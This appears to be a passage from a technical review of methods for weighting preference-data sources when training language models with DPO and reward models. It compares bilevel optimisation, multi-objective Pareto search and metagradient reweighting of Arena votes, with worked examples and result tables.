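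Clipping probably helps by stopping training on each source at the right time. Without it, the main model's loss on the coding data fell below the specialist's within half an epoch. Its MBPP score was 48.56, slightly lower than before DPO, which Corrado and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They saved checkpoints only every half epoch, so even the first one came after the loss had fallen below the specialist's. Ordinary DPO might have the same problem, in which case earlier checkpoints could have improved the default mixtures' scores.

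There is also little information about chance variation, because Corrado and colleagues trained one model per method and experiment. But the ablations include something close to a repeat. With equal fixed weights, AMA-R and AMA-S are almost the same procedure, since both draw equally from the sources and give every pair about the same weight. Yet their averages differ by 0.56 points, and their AlpacaEval scores are 9.69 and 13.90. The 0.6-point gain over equal weights in the second experiment is barely larger than that difference in averages.

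In a later study, *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) did use several seeds, and found little benefit from group weights alone. Their method combines worst-group weights with protection against changes in the prompts and against wrong or shifting preferences. They trained on six clusters of short emotional texts, which each made up between 3% and 40% of the data, then tested with all six equally common. The table shows accuracy on the worst cluster for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with standard deviations over three runs.

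| Training method | Worst-cluster accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 76.15% ± 0.92 |
| Group weights only | 76.76% ± 1.40 |
| Preference protection only | 77.98% ± 0.92 |
| Prompt protection only | 80.43% ± 2.12 |
| All three | 81.65% ± 0.62 |

Group weights made no difference to the worst cluster in this test on a second model, Llama-3.2-1B. This is only weak evidence about mixtures of preference sources, because the clusters come from one dataset and a single reward model labelled all the pairs. Jian and Yang also allowed at most 20% of the total weight to move away from the training proportions.

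Their protection against wrong preferences may be more useful for noisy sources. If up to a share $\rho$ of a group's labels could be wrong, the worst-case loss for a pair with score difference $m$ is

$$-\log \sigma(m) + \rho \max\{m, 0\}$$

For $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5, this is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.3$, $m$ is about 0.85, which is also the score difference that minimises the expected loss when 30% of labels are flipped at random. Like clipping, the penalty keeps the model from becoming too confident, but it requires an estimate of the noise instead of a specialist. A developer could set a different $\rho$ for each source and keep the noisy sources in the mixture.

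### Cost and use for reward models

Each specialist trains only on its own source, so training all of them takes as many steps as one DPO run on the combined data. Together with the main run, this takes twice the compute of ordinary DPO, regardless of the number of sources, which is less than trying three or more mixtures by hand. The specialists can train in parallel.

The method produces a trained model rather than mixture weights for later use. The closest thing to a test of reuse is an ablation that fixed the weights at their average from a search. Compared with the full method, this lost only 0.3 points with reweighting but 2.5 with resampling. Both runs and the specialists used the same model size as the search, so the experiments don't test whether weights transfer across model sizes.

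Corrado and colleagues used accuracy on preference pairs to choose checkpoints, but they report only scores for generated text, not accuracy as a reward model. They leave reward modelling to future work. The algorithm would need little change, because the Bradley-Terry loss could replace the DPO loss, and the specialists would be reward models each trained on one source.

Smaller specialists would take less compute to train, and Corrado and colleagues point to DoReMi and RegMix as methods that already rely on small models. Using them is riskier in AutoMixAlign because of clipping. If a small specialist reaches a loss of only 0.50 on a pair where a full-size one would reach 0.30, the main model stops learning from that pair at 0.50. A specialist that is too weak would therefore limit the main model directly, as well as distort the weights.

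## Bilevel search for weights that serve several preference criteria

AutoMixAlign raises a source's weight when the main model performs worse on that source than a specialist model does, whether or not the source is useful. Bilevel optimization avoids this by evaluating the weights on a separate target set. RegMix and the mixing laws also evaluate weights on a target set, but they do it by training models on many mixtures. Gradient methods instead calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the target loss, and adjust all the weights together while a model trains.

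### The gradient of the target loss

A source's weight affects the target loss only through the trained model $\theta^*$. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, give the derivative for the weights of single examples, and the same formula holds for sources:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial \alpha_i} = -\,\nabla L_i(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta^*)$$

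The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss and describes its curvature. If the two gradients point in similar directions after the correction for curvature, more weight on the source lowers the target loss. The formula is impractical for language models because every update of the mixture weights needs a fully trained model, and $H$ has $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ entries for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

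FastMix differentiates the target loss through only one training step. Tan and colleagues treat each mixture weight as a multiplier on a source's loss, so the derivative with respect to the weight of source $i$ is $-\eta\, \nabla L_i \cdot \nabla L_{\text{target}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The method needs only one proxy model and alternates between updating the model and updating the weights.

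This shortcut favours sources that help quickly. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the target gradient is (0.1, 0.01). A chat source has the gradient (1, 0) and a science source has (0, 1). The chat source looks ten times as valuable as the science source after one step, but the exact formula gives the reverse ratio because training can move much further in the flatter direction.

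The shortcut did well at supervised fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues searched over data from eight domains with a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting mixture. That model averaged 65.4 on four tests of mathematics, coding and science, compared with 59.9 for the next best method, CLIMB, which trains proxies in rounds and narrows the range of mixtures each time. The search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with about 116 for RegMix and 117 for CLIMB. It used less compute because it trained only one proxy, while RegMix and CLIMB each trained 64, at about 1.8 GPU-hours per proxy. RegMix also had only eight runs per domain here, compared with about 30 in its original search.

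Tan and colleagues report that in their industrial work, proxies below 0.5 billion parameters gave very noisy weights, and that RegMix had the same problem. They also found that a hard cap on repetition, for example at three times a source's original size, was more reliable than a penalty against lopsided mixtures.

### Two copies of one model

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, had earlier avoided the Hessian in a different way, by training two copies of the model. The plain copy $\phi$ trains on the weighted sources alone. The informed copy $\theta$ also trains on the target set. The search solves

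$$\min_{\alpha,\,\theta}\; L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \gamma \Big[ \sum_i \alpha_i L_i(\theta) - \min_{\phi} \sum_i \alpha_i L_i(\phi) \Big]$$

The bracket measures how far the informed copy is from the best fit to the weighted sources, and a large $\gamma$ keeps that distance small. The derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $\gamma\,[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\phi)]$. If the loss on a mathematics source is 0.47 for the informed copy and 0.50 for the plain one, training on the target set also lowered the loss on that source, so its weight rises.

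The rule resembles DoReMi's excess loss, as *TANDEM* (2026) points out, but DoReMi's reference model is frozen and is not trained on a target set. *TANDEM* also uses two copies and trains both for several steps before each change of weights. This averages out some noise, which matters because gradients from different batches agreed less in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The paper also proves that equal weights solve the problem if the target counts every source equally and the model does as well on new examples as on its training data. A search is therefore most useful when sources are small enough to overfit or when the target differs from the training data. Preference data often meets both conditions.

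Pan, Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on mixtures where the right weighting was already known. When they replaced the outputs in 90% of the training examples with a full stop, the search gave the corrupted source almost no weight. They then used the learned weights to choose 10,000 or 20,000 fine-tuning examples from millions.

| Model | Test | Uniform weights | Best other method | ScaleBiO |
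|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench, chat (0–10) | 6.11 | 6.89 | 7.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, mathematics (%) | 53.6 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K | 65.0 | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 56.3 | 57.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | GSM8K | 78.1 | Out of memory | 87.1 |

Weights learned on Llama-3-8B also raised the MT-Bench score of Llama-3-70B from 7.85 to 8.05, so the gain transferred, though it was small and measured on 80 questions. Learned weights differed much more between model families than within one. Pan, Zhang and colleagues suspect this reflects differences in pretraining data. In pretraining, *BLISS* (2025) similarly found that weights learned with a 134-million-parameter proxy stayed close to those learned directly on a 300-million-parameter model, although the proxy had been aligned with the larger model's outputs.

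Ivanova and Ablin show that when the weights are updated while the model is still learning, nearly all the weight can end up on a few examples if the weights move much faster than the model. In their toy regression, half the training data matched the target. The exact method spread its weight almost evenly over the matching half, while simultaneous updates kept only a few points and gave a worse model. Taking small steps for the weights reduces the problem but slows the search.

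A source weight also cannot repair bad labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that ideal bilevel weights would recover the solution that DPO reaches on clean labels, but those weights depend on which response a label favours. Suppose 90% of careful judges prefer response A, and 30% of labels are then flipped at random. The share of recorded labels favouring A falls to 66%. To restore 90%, labels for A need about 4.6 times the weight of labels for B. A single weight for the source multiplies both sets of labels equally, so the share stays at 66%.

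### Trade-offs between criteria

Pan, Zhang and colleagues warn that weights tuned to a single loss may neglect safety or ethics, and they recommend using several objectives. In *A Tale of Two Problems*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) developed a bilevel method for multiple objectives and used it to set dataset weights for a reward model. They targeted five validation losses, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

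With several losses, there is usually no single best mixture. One mixture dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A mixture that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, so any change that improves one criterion worsens at least one other. The losses of all Pareto optimal mixtures form the Pareto front.

To pick a point on the front, the developer supplies a preference vector: positive numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_S$ that sum to one, one for each criterion. The weighted-Chebyshev objective minimises the largest weighted loss:

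$$\min_{\alpha}\; \max_{s}\; \lambda_s f_s\big(\theta^*(\alpha)\big)$$

where $f_s$ is the validation loss on criterion $s$. Take three invented mixtures, none of which dominates another. The last three columns give the largest weighted loss for different preferences, with helpfulness listed first.

| Mixture | Helpfulness loss | Verbosity loss | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
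| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | **0.16** | 0.48 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.42 | **0.21** | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.48 | **0.16** |

Equal preferences select B, a strong preference for helpfulness selects A, and a strong preference for verbosity selects C. A weighted sum of the losses would never select B. With equal preferences, the sum is 0.40 for A and C but 0.42 for B, and any other preferences favour either A or C even more. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes this as a general limit of weighted sums, which miss any non-convex part of the front.

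### The penalty algorithm

Zhang and colleagues turn the nested problem into a single function that ordinary gradient descent can minimise. They introduce a ceiling $\rho$ on all the weighted losses and a slack $\delta_s \ge 0$ for each criterion, which is the gap between its weighted loss and the ceiling. They also replace the instruction to train the model fully with the condition that the gradient of its training loss $g$ is zero. Violations of these conditions become penalties:

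$$P = \rho + \frac{u}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\, g(\alpha,\theta)\big\|^2 + \frac{v}{2} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \big(\lambda_s f_s(\theta) + \delta_s - \rho\big)^2$$

Each step updates the ceiling, the mixture weights, the model and the slacks together by gradient descent on $P$, then resets any negative slack to zero. The method needs no inner training loop or Hessian inversion.

With $S$ criteria, the average squared violation of the optimality conditions after $T$ steps is at most proportional to $S/\sqrt{T}$. Going from one criterion to five therefore takes 25 times as many steps for the same bound. The result is a Pareto stationary point, where no small permitted change improves every criterion at once, though a better mixture may exist further away.

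In the proof for random batches, the batch size grows as $T^{5/4}$, but the experiments used fixed batches of 256 and 32. More seriously, the method assumes a convex training loss, for which a zero gradient always means a minimum. A neural network's loss can also have a zero gradient at a saddle point or a poor local minimum. The proof's rank condition also limits the number of flat directions in the training loss to the number of source weights. That limit would be three in the reward model experiment, while large networks normally have many more flat directions.

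*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses those flat directions. Models with nearly the same training loss can differ greatly on the target set, so the method generates several candidate models, selects the one with the lowest target loss and then computes the gradient for the mixture weights. It had the best mathematics scores on all four language models tested, but it uses a single target loss and does not handle conflicting criteria.

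### The reward model experiment

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, in which people rate each response from 0 to 4 on the five criteria. Their reward model is a small multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, that takes 500 numbers from a language model as input. They report a depth of 500 and a width of 5, but these are probably swapped. With five layers of 500 units, the model would have roughly 1.3 million parameters. They train it on scores with squared error rather than on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

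The three training sets contain identical prompts and responses. One carries the coherence scores, another the verbosity scores, and the last random scores. This makes the problem much simpler than weighting real preference sources. For a predicted score $\hat{s}$ and a response with scores $s_1, s_2, s_3$,

$$\sum_n \alpha_n (\hat{s} - s_n)^2 = \Big(\hat{s} - \sum_n \alpha_n s_n\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

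The weights only blend three labels into one. If a response has a coherence score of 4, a verbosity score of 1 and a randomly assigned score of 2, then weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a training target of 2.7. Differences in prompts, dataset size and repetition play no part.

The baselines were MOML, MoCo and FORUM, three other bilevel methods for several objectives. On a plot of 1/loss, the new method covered an area 1.36 times as large as FORUM's, 1.56 times MoCo's and 1.67 times MOML's. Areas exaggerate such differences, since a 17% rise in 1/loss on every criterion is enough to increase the area by 36%. The new method finished 3,000 steps in about 70 seconds, while the baselines, which run 50 inner steps for each update of the weights, took from over 500 to over 20,000 seconds.

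Some of the advantage in loss may come from how the experiment measured it. The penalty function contains the validation losses, so its gradient trains the model on the validation sets as well as changing the mixture weights, and the results are losses on those same sets. A fairer test would train a new model with the learned mixture weights and measure it on fresh data, as both Tan and colleagues and Pan, Zhang and colleagues did.

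The preference vectors are not very informative about compromise either. Each main run put 0.96 on one criterion and 0.01 on each of the other four. The preferred criterion then has the largest weighted loss unless another criterion's loss is more than 96 times as high, so the search is effectively minimising one loss. Extra runs with weights of 0.84 and 0.04 have the same problem unless another loss is more than 21 times as high. Two further baselines that used weighted sums explored the front less regularly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the front's shape. But with 0.96 on one criterion, a weighted sum is almost the same objective as the largest weighted loss, so differences between the optimisers probably explain most of the gap.

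Zhang and colleagues do not report the learned weights, so it is unknown whether the search gave the random scores less weight. They also do not include a reward model trained with equal weights, so the experiment compares search methods but does not show whether searching works better than weighting equally.

### The Llama experiments

The second application fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to imitate responses, without a reward model or preference pairs. One training set contains responses with an average score of at least 2.5, and the other contains those with an average of 2 or less. The validation set for each criterion contains responses that scored at least 3 on that criterion.

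Zhang and colleagues summarise the results by hypervolume, the volume of the region between a fixed reference point and the solutions a method finds. With five criteria, modest differences on each one multiply into a large difference in volume, so the table also gives the side length of a five-dimensional cube with the same volume. It includes results from a repeat of the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

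| Method | Hypervolume, 1B | Side of cube, 1B | Hypervolume, 3B | Side of cube, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.47 × 10⁻² | 0.48 | 4.87 | 1.37 |
| MOML | 7.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 | 0.848 | 0.97 |
| MoCo | 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 8.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.24 |

The new method outperforms MOML, but by much less than the hypervolumes suggest. At 1 billion parameters, its hypervolume is about 35,000 times MOML's, but the side of a cube of equal volume is only eight times as long. This figure also depends on the reference point, because a method whose losses lie close to it gets almost no volume. At 3 billion parameters, the side is only 1.4 times as long. Zhang and colleagues also report a measure based on ratios between losses. By its usual definition, MOML's loss was at most about 17% higher on any criterion.

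The researchers also ran the search on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where different preference vectors again led to different trade-offs. Each search started from scratch on the model it was meant to improve. The learned weights aren't available, so we can't check whether searching on the 1-billion-parameter model gives a similar mixture to searching on the larger ones, and nobody trained a larger model using the mixture weights found on the smaller one.

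## Metagradient weighting of Arena preference data

In October 2026, Driss and colleagues published the most direct test so far of learned weights for reward models. They trained a reward model on real preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and compared it with one trained with equal weights on all pairs. Zhang and colleagues did neither in their bilevel search. The new method is also finer-grained because it learns a separate weight for each pair.

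### Differentiating through training

The metagradient measures, for each training pair, how much the final target loss would change if that pair's weight rose slightly. FastMix estimates such derivatives from a single training step. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates them exactly through a whole training run, using the REPLAY algorithm.

With plain gradient descent, step $t$ of training changes the model's parameters from $\theta_t$ to

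$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch, $w_i$ the data weight of pair $i$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. After the last step $T$, the algorithm computes the gradient of the target loss, $\Delta_T = \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_T)$. It then goes back through the run one step at a time, computing

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t) \cdot \Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \Delta_t = (I - \eta H_t)\, \Delta_{t+1}$$

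where $H_t$ is the curvature of the weighted loss on that batch. The first formula gives the effect of each pair in the batch. The second accounts for later training, which may undo part of a change made at step $t$. Optimizers such as AdamW need longer formulas but the same backward pass.

The number of steps can decide which data looks valuable. In the previous section's example, the science source helps more slowly than the chat source but for longer. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated values are:

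| Steps differentiated through | Value of chat source | Value of science source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 23 | 0.091 | 0.023 |
| 234 | 0.100 | 0.209 |
| No limit | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The backward pass needs the state of the model and optimizer at every step. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model with AdamW, one state takes about 6 gigabytes, so a run of 1,215 steps would fill more than 7 terabytes. REPLAY keeps only a few states and recomputes the others as needed. Ilyas and Engstrom found that computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as the training run.

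The compute needed for a metagradient doesn't depend on the number of data weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient is enough to estimate the effect of removing any subset of the training data. But each target loss needs its own metagradient, so Driss and colleagues average the losses on all target pairs into one.

These estimates hold only for small changes. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model without a random 1% of its data, the correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.97. Predictions became less accurate when they removed 20%. Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a weight should roughly double its effect. Many standard training set-ups fail this condition, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether the estimates are valid depends on the training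 recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom could often restore smoothness by training a model for a few hundred steps before the run they differentiated. A reward model built on a pretrained language model has had far more training than that, except in its new scoring layer.

### Updating the weights in segments

The simplest search trains the model once, computes the metagradient, changes the weights and starts again. If $g_i$ is the metagradient for pair $i$ and $\mu$ is a step size, the update is

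$$w_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; w_i - \mu\, g_i\}$$

All weights start at 1. Since each update takes as much computation as several training runs, Driss and colleagues usually divide a run into 10 or 20 segments. The model trains on one segment, then the algorithm computes the target loss, goes back through that segment alone and updates the weights. Training then continues with the next segment. After a full pass over the data, the model returns to its starting point but the weights keep their new values.

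Dividing a run into segments reduces the compute needed for the search but also shortens the metagradient's horizon. With ten segments, a 234-step run has a horizon of 23 steps. At that horizon, the chat source in the table still looks four times as valuable as the science source. Driss and colleagues tested the extreme case, differentiating through one step at a time, on 30,000 human pairs. This gave much worse results than differentiating through the full 234-step pass. They suggest this may explain some earlier disappointing results with learned weights, because methods such as *DataRater* (2025), which learns a function that weights any piece of data, differentiate through only a few steps.

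In the main comparison with other methods, each update used only the sign of the metagradient and moved the weight by 0.1. A pair appears in one segment per pass, so its weight changes once per pass, after the model has trained on it. The first pass is therefore ordinary training with equal weights. By the tenth pass, each weight has been updated nine times and lies between 0.1 and 1.9, so no pair has been removed completely.

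### From one weight per pair to one weight per source

A separate weight for each pair has two disadvantages. The number of weights grows with the dataset, and a newly collected pair has no weight at all. Driss and colleagues therefore also learn a rule that computes a weight from the text:

$$w_i = \log\big(1 + e^{\,a \cdot \phi(z_i) + b}\big)$$

Here $\phi(z_i)$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A frozen OpenAI model embeds the prompt and the two responses separately, using 1,536 numbers for each text. The search learns the 4,608 coefficients in $a$ and the constant $b$. The outer function keeps every weight positive. If the exponent is $-3$, the weight is 0.05, and if it is 3, the weight is 3.05.

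By the chain rule, the gradient for each coefficient is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's metagradient times the coefficient's effect on that pair's weight. On 45,000 human pairs with up to 2,000 science and coding pairs mixed in, the weighting rule gave about the same test loss as separate weights across three random seeds, with roughly a tenth as many numbers to learn.

However, the rule adds separate contributions from the prompt and each response. It can learn to give more weight to mathematics prompts, or less weight to pairs whose preferred response has a certain style, but it has no term for whether a response answers its prompt.

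Mixture weights are the special case in which the only feature is the source. Suppose $\phi(z_i)$ has one entry per source, with a 1 for the source that pair $i$ comes from and 0 elsewhere. Every pair from source $s$ then has the same data weight $v_s$, and

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{i \in D_s} \frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i}$$

The gradient for a source is the sum over its pairs. For mixture weights $\alpha_s$ that sum to one, the data weight is $n\alpha_s/|D_s|$, where $n$ is the total number of pairs, so the gradient is $n$ times the average over the source. In an invented example, a chat source has four pairs and a science source has two:

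| Source | Metagradients of its pairs | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.04, −0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Science | −0.03, −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The sums are equal, but the science source has the lower average, so moving some of the mixture weight from chat to science reduces the target loss. A search with one weight per source can do no more than this. A search with one weight per pair can also lower the weights of the two harmful chat pairs and raise the weights of the other two.

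Unlike a single weight per source, a separate weight for each pair can correct a bias in the labels by favouring pairs whose labels agree with the target set.

Driss and colleagues compared learned weights with equal weights on all the data, which keep the sources in their natural proportions. They did not test one weight per source, so their results don't show how much of the gain a good mixture of sources could have achieved.

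### Arena votes and two target sets

The human training data combines two public collections of votes by Arena's visitors. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, released the larger collection, which covers votes from April to July 2025. Its conversations are in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English. Driss and colleagues kept the 155,577 pairs from the two collections that had a single prompt and a clear winner. The 10,000 bot-flagged examples form a separate set.

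The synthetic labels from Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human votes 68% of the time. The votes contain mistakes too, so Gemini wasn't necessarily wrong on the other 32%. If Gemini and the voters each made independent mistakes on 20% of pairs, they would agree 68% of the time.

The searches used two target sets, STEM and Expert. STEM contains science, mathematics and coding pairs from HelpSteer3 and Tulu 2.5, labelled by qualified annotators or by mathematical correctness. Half of its 13,592 pairs guide the search and half are for testing. Expert contains Arena votes on difficult prompts, with 3,000 pairs for the search and 547 for testing.

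The "Expert" label describes the prompts, not the voters. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model tagged about 5.5% of prompts as expert-level based on the prompt alone. Ordinary visitors cast the votes, so Expert is a less reliable standard of correctness than STEM.

All seven authors work for Arena or Hiddenweights, and both companies have a commercial interest in the results. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew), which also names co-author Anastasios Angelopoulos as a co-founder. Hiddenweights is building systems that automate AI training, including data mixing and reward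 modelling, and lists co-author Andrew Ilyas as co-founder and chief scientist. The human votes and the data behind both target sets are public, so other researchers can check most of the findings.

### Results on science and coding

These experiments used Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the base model. The first test compared learned weights with three selection methods, which use gradients to score each pair's contribution to the target and then delete the lowest-scoring pairs. Training on all 155,577 human pairs with learned weights gave a STEM test loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than with equal weights. The best selection method, TRAK, reached 0.619.

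| Selection method | STEM loss, keeping 90% | STEM loss, keeping 10% | Shorter response preferred, keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45.3% |
| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 | 80.6% |

Keeping only 10% of the pairs led to losses far above 0.693, the loss from guessing. Driss and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model may have learned to judge by length, since voters preferred the shorter response in about 40% of pairs in the full dataset but in 81% of those TracIn selected. Repetition may also have contributed. To keep the number of training steps equal, the researchers repeated the selected pairs to match the original dataset's size, so at 10% each pair appeared ten times. At 90%, repetition was negligible and the comparison is more informative.

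Learned weights also did better on three smaller training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033. The test set has 6,796 pairs, so margins of that size are unlikely to come from the choice of test pairs. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because each selection result comes from a single run.

In a separate experiment with the same 155,577 pairs and the same target, the STEM loss was 0.6631 with equal weights and 0.5572 with learned weights, a 16% reduction. The reduction in the other experiment was almost the same, at 15%. The two experiments have different baselines, so the difference between their losses with learned weights (0.578 and 0.557) doesn't measure progress in the method.

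Some of this gain may come from the size of the score differences rather than better ranking. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, always with a score difference of 1.6. Its loss is 0.664. Shrinking every difference to 0.85 lowers the loss to 0.611 without changing any ranking, which would account for half of the improvement in the second experiment. Accuracy, or the rescaled loss described earlier, would show how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

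The search took considerable compute for such a small model. On 77,000 human pairs, it needed 58.3 GPU-hours to reach the point where no other tested method had a lower loss for the same compute or less. On 30,000 human pairs plus the bot data, it needed 48.8 GPU-hours to reach that point. The losses were 0.635 and 0.637, respectively. The estimates for the selection methods omit some of the compute they used, so the comparison, if anything, favors them.

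By the earlier estimate, a regression search over ten sources would probably take 14 to 28 GPU-hours with proxies of this size. The metagradient search therefore takes perhaps two to four times as many GPU-hours, but it sets tens of thousands of weights instead of ten.

### Bot activity and synthetic labels

To test the method on contaminated data, Driss and colleagues added the 10,000 bot examples to between 10,000 and 100,000 human pairs and used Expert as the target. With equal weights, the bot data harmed the reward model, especially when there were few human pairs. Learned weights restored its performance in almost all cases.

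The search had no access to Arena's flags, but the flagged examples' weights still fell relative to those of the human pairs. A developer would delete flagged examples anyway, so the result matters mainly for unnoticed contamination. A single low weight for the whole source should also do well in this case.

The synthetic-label experiment compared reward models trained on 45,000 human-labelled pairs, 110,000 other pairs labelled by Gemini, and all 155,000 together. With equal weights, the human pairs alone gave the best model and the Gemini pairs alone the worst. Adding the Gemini pairs to the human ones therefore made the model worse, despite more than tripling the amount of data.

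Learned weights changed this order. The model trained only on Gemini's labels came much closer to the one trained on human labels, and the model trained on both sets of labels did best. Adding synthetic labels to human ones therefore helped only when the search set each pair's weight.

The test was somewhat unfavourable to Gemini. Expert contains votes from the same kind of visitors as the human training data, so Gemini's label would count as wrong whenever Gemini was right and the voters were not. STEM would have been a more neutral target. Gemini's pairs made up 71% of the combined data, and reducing that share by hand might have produced part of the gain.

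### Overfitting the target set

The model never trains on the target pairs, but the search can still overfit them by choosing training pairs that happen to suit their peculiarities. When Driss and colleagues trained on all the human pairs with Expert as the target, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but further updates raised it while continuing to fit the target set. They saw notable overfitting again with 60,000 and 100,000 human pairs plus the bot data.

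This is unsurprising because the search fits 155,577 weights to 3,000 target pairs, or about 52 weights per pair. STEM has more than twice as many target pairs, which lowers the ratio to 23, and its test loss fell on nearly every pass. The embedding rule would have only 1.5 adjustable numbers per Expert pair, although it was tested on other targets. Mixture weights for ten sources should be much safer still.

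The main protection was early stopping, in which the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 100 separate pairs. With so few pairs, it would be hard to tell which of two similar checkpoints is better, because the difference in their losses has a standard error of about 0.013 under the earlier assumptions about measurement noise. A developer with several thousand trusted pairs could easily reserve 500 or 1,000 for choosing a checkpoint.

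### Using target data for training instead

Trusted pairs can be used as the target or added directly to the training data. Driss and colleagues compared these two uses with 33,000 human pairs and between a quarter and all of the 6,796 STEM pairs. They used the STEM pairs only for training, only as the target, or for both, with 250 as the target and the rest for training.

The split had the lowest test loss at every budget. With a quarter of the STEM pairs, for example, training on 1,449 and holding back 250 as the target set did better than training on all 1,699. A small target set therefore helped more than training on the same pairs, but most of the trusted data was still best used for training. Part of the benefit may come from raising the weight of the STEM pairs within a much larger human dataset, which a source weight could also do.

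The paper also contains three theorems on when learned weights beat training on the source data and then fine-tuning on the target. They concern linear regression with two useful features and very many weak, irrelevant ones. The irrelevant features let a model fit a small target set perfectly without learning the right rule. The theorems assume an exhaustive search instead of metagradients. This search tries every subset containing a fixed share of the source data, less than half, and keeps the one whose fitted model has the lowest target loss.

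In the first theorem, about half the source labels are correct and the others have an error of size $\delta$ linked to one of the useful features. As the source data grows, the perfect search finds a clean subset and its error falls to zero. Fine-tuning is left with an error of at least

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\pi} \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + n'}\right)^2$$

where $n'$ is the number of target examples and $\lambda$ is the combined strength of the irrelevant features. With 3,000 target examples, this is $0.04\,\delta^2$ if $\lambda = 3{,}000$ but only about $2 \times 10^{-8}\,\delta^2$ if $\lambda = 1$. The guaranteed advantage can thus be substantial or negligible.

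The second theorem shows that, as errors grow without limit, the search rejects every corrupted example, provided enough clean ones exist. Unlimited error is a poor model of preference labels, which can be flipped but not arbitrarily wrong. A flipped pair adds only a limited amount to the gradient, so it's harder to detect than an extreme outlier in a regression.

In the third theorem, all labels are correct, but the target inputs vary in different directions from the source inputs. Choosing suitable examples can then steer the model towards the features that matter for the target. But if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the search does no better than training on all the examples.

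None of this guarantees that metagradient updates find the best weights. With 1,000 source examples, there are more than $10^{290}$ subsets of 400, but gradient steps follow only one path, starting from equal weights. The theorems also largely exclude overfitting by assumption. In their setting, only two coefficients ultimately matter, so as few as four target examples can guide a search over any number of subsets. By contrast, the search on 155,577 Arena pairs overfitted a target set of 3,000.

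### Ranking chatbots as the target

A metagradient can target any measure that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, not just a loss on preference pairs. Driss and colleagues applied this to training reward models that rank chatbots. They average the reward model's scores over each chatbot's responses and use rank correlation to compare the resulting order with the order implied by human votes.

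Ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they have no useful gradient. The search replaces them with soft ranks:

$$\tilde{r}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\left(\frac{u_j - u_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $u_i$ is chatbot $i$'s average score and $\tau$ controls the amount of smoothing. Three chatbots with average scores of 2, 1 and 0 have soft ranks of 1.14, 2.00 and 2.86 when $\tau = 0.5$. The search maximises the ordinary correlation between the soft ranks from the reward model and those from the votes. The reward model itself still trains with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss.

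| Training loss | Target for the weights | Rank correlation | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None (equal weights) | 0.541 | 7.91 |
| Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry loss | 0.565 | 7.67 |
| Soft ranks | None (equal weights) | 0.325 | 9.05 |
| Bradley-Terry | Soft ranks | 0.625 | 7.31 |

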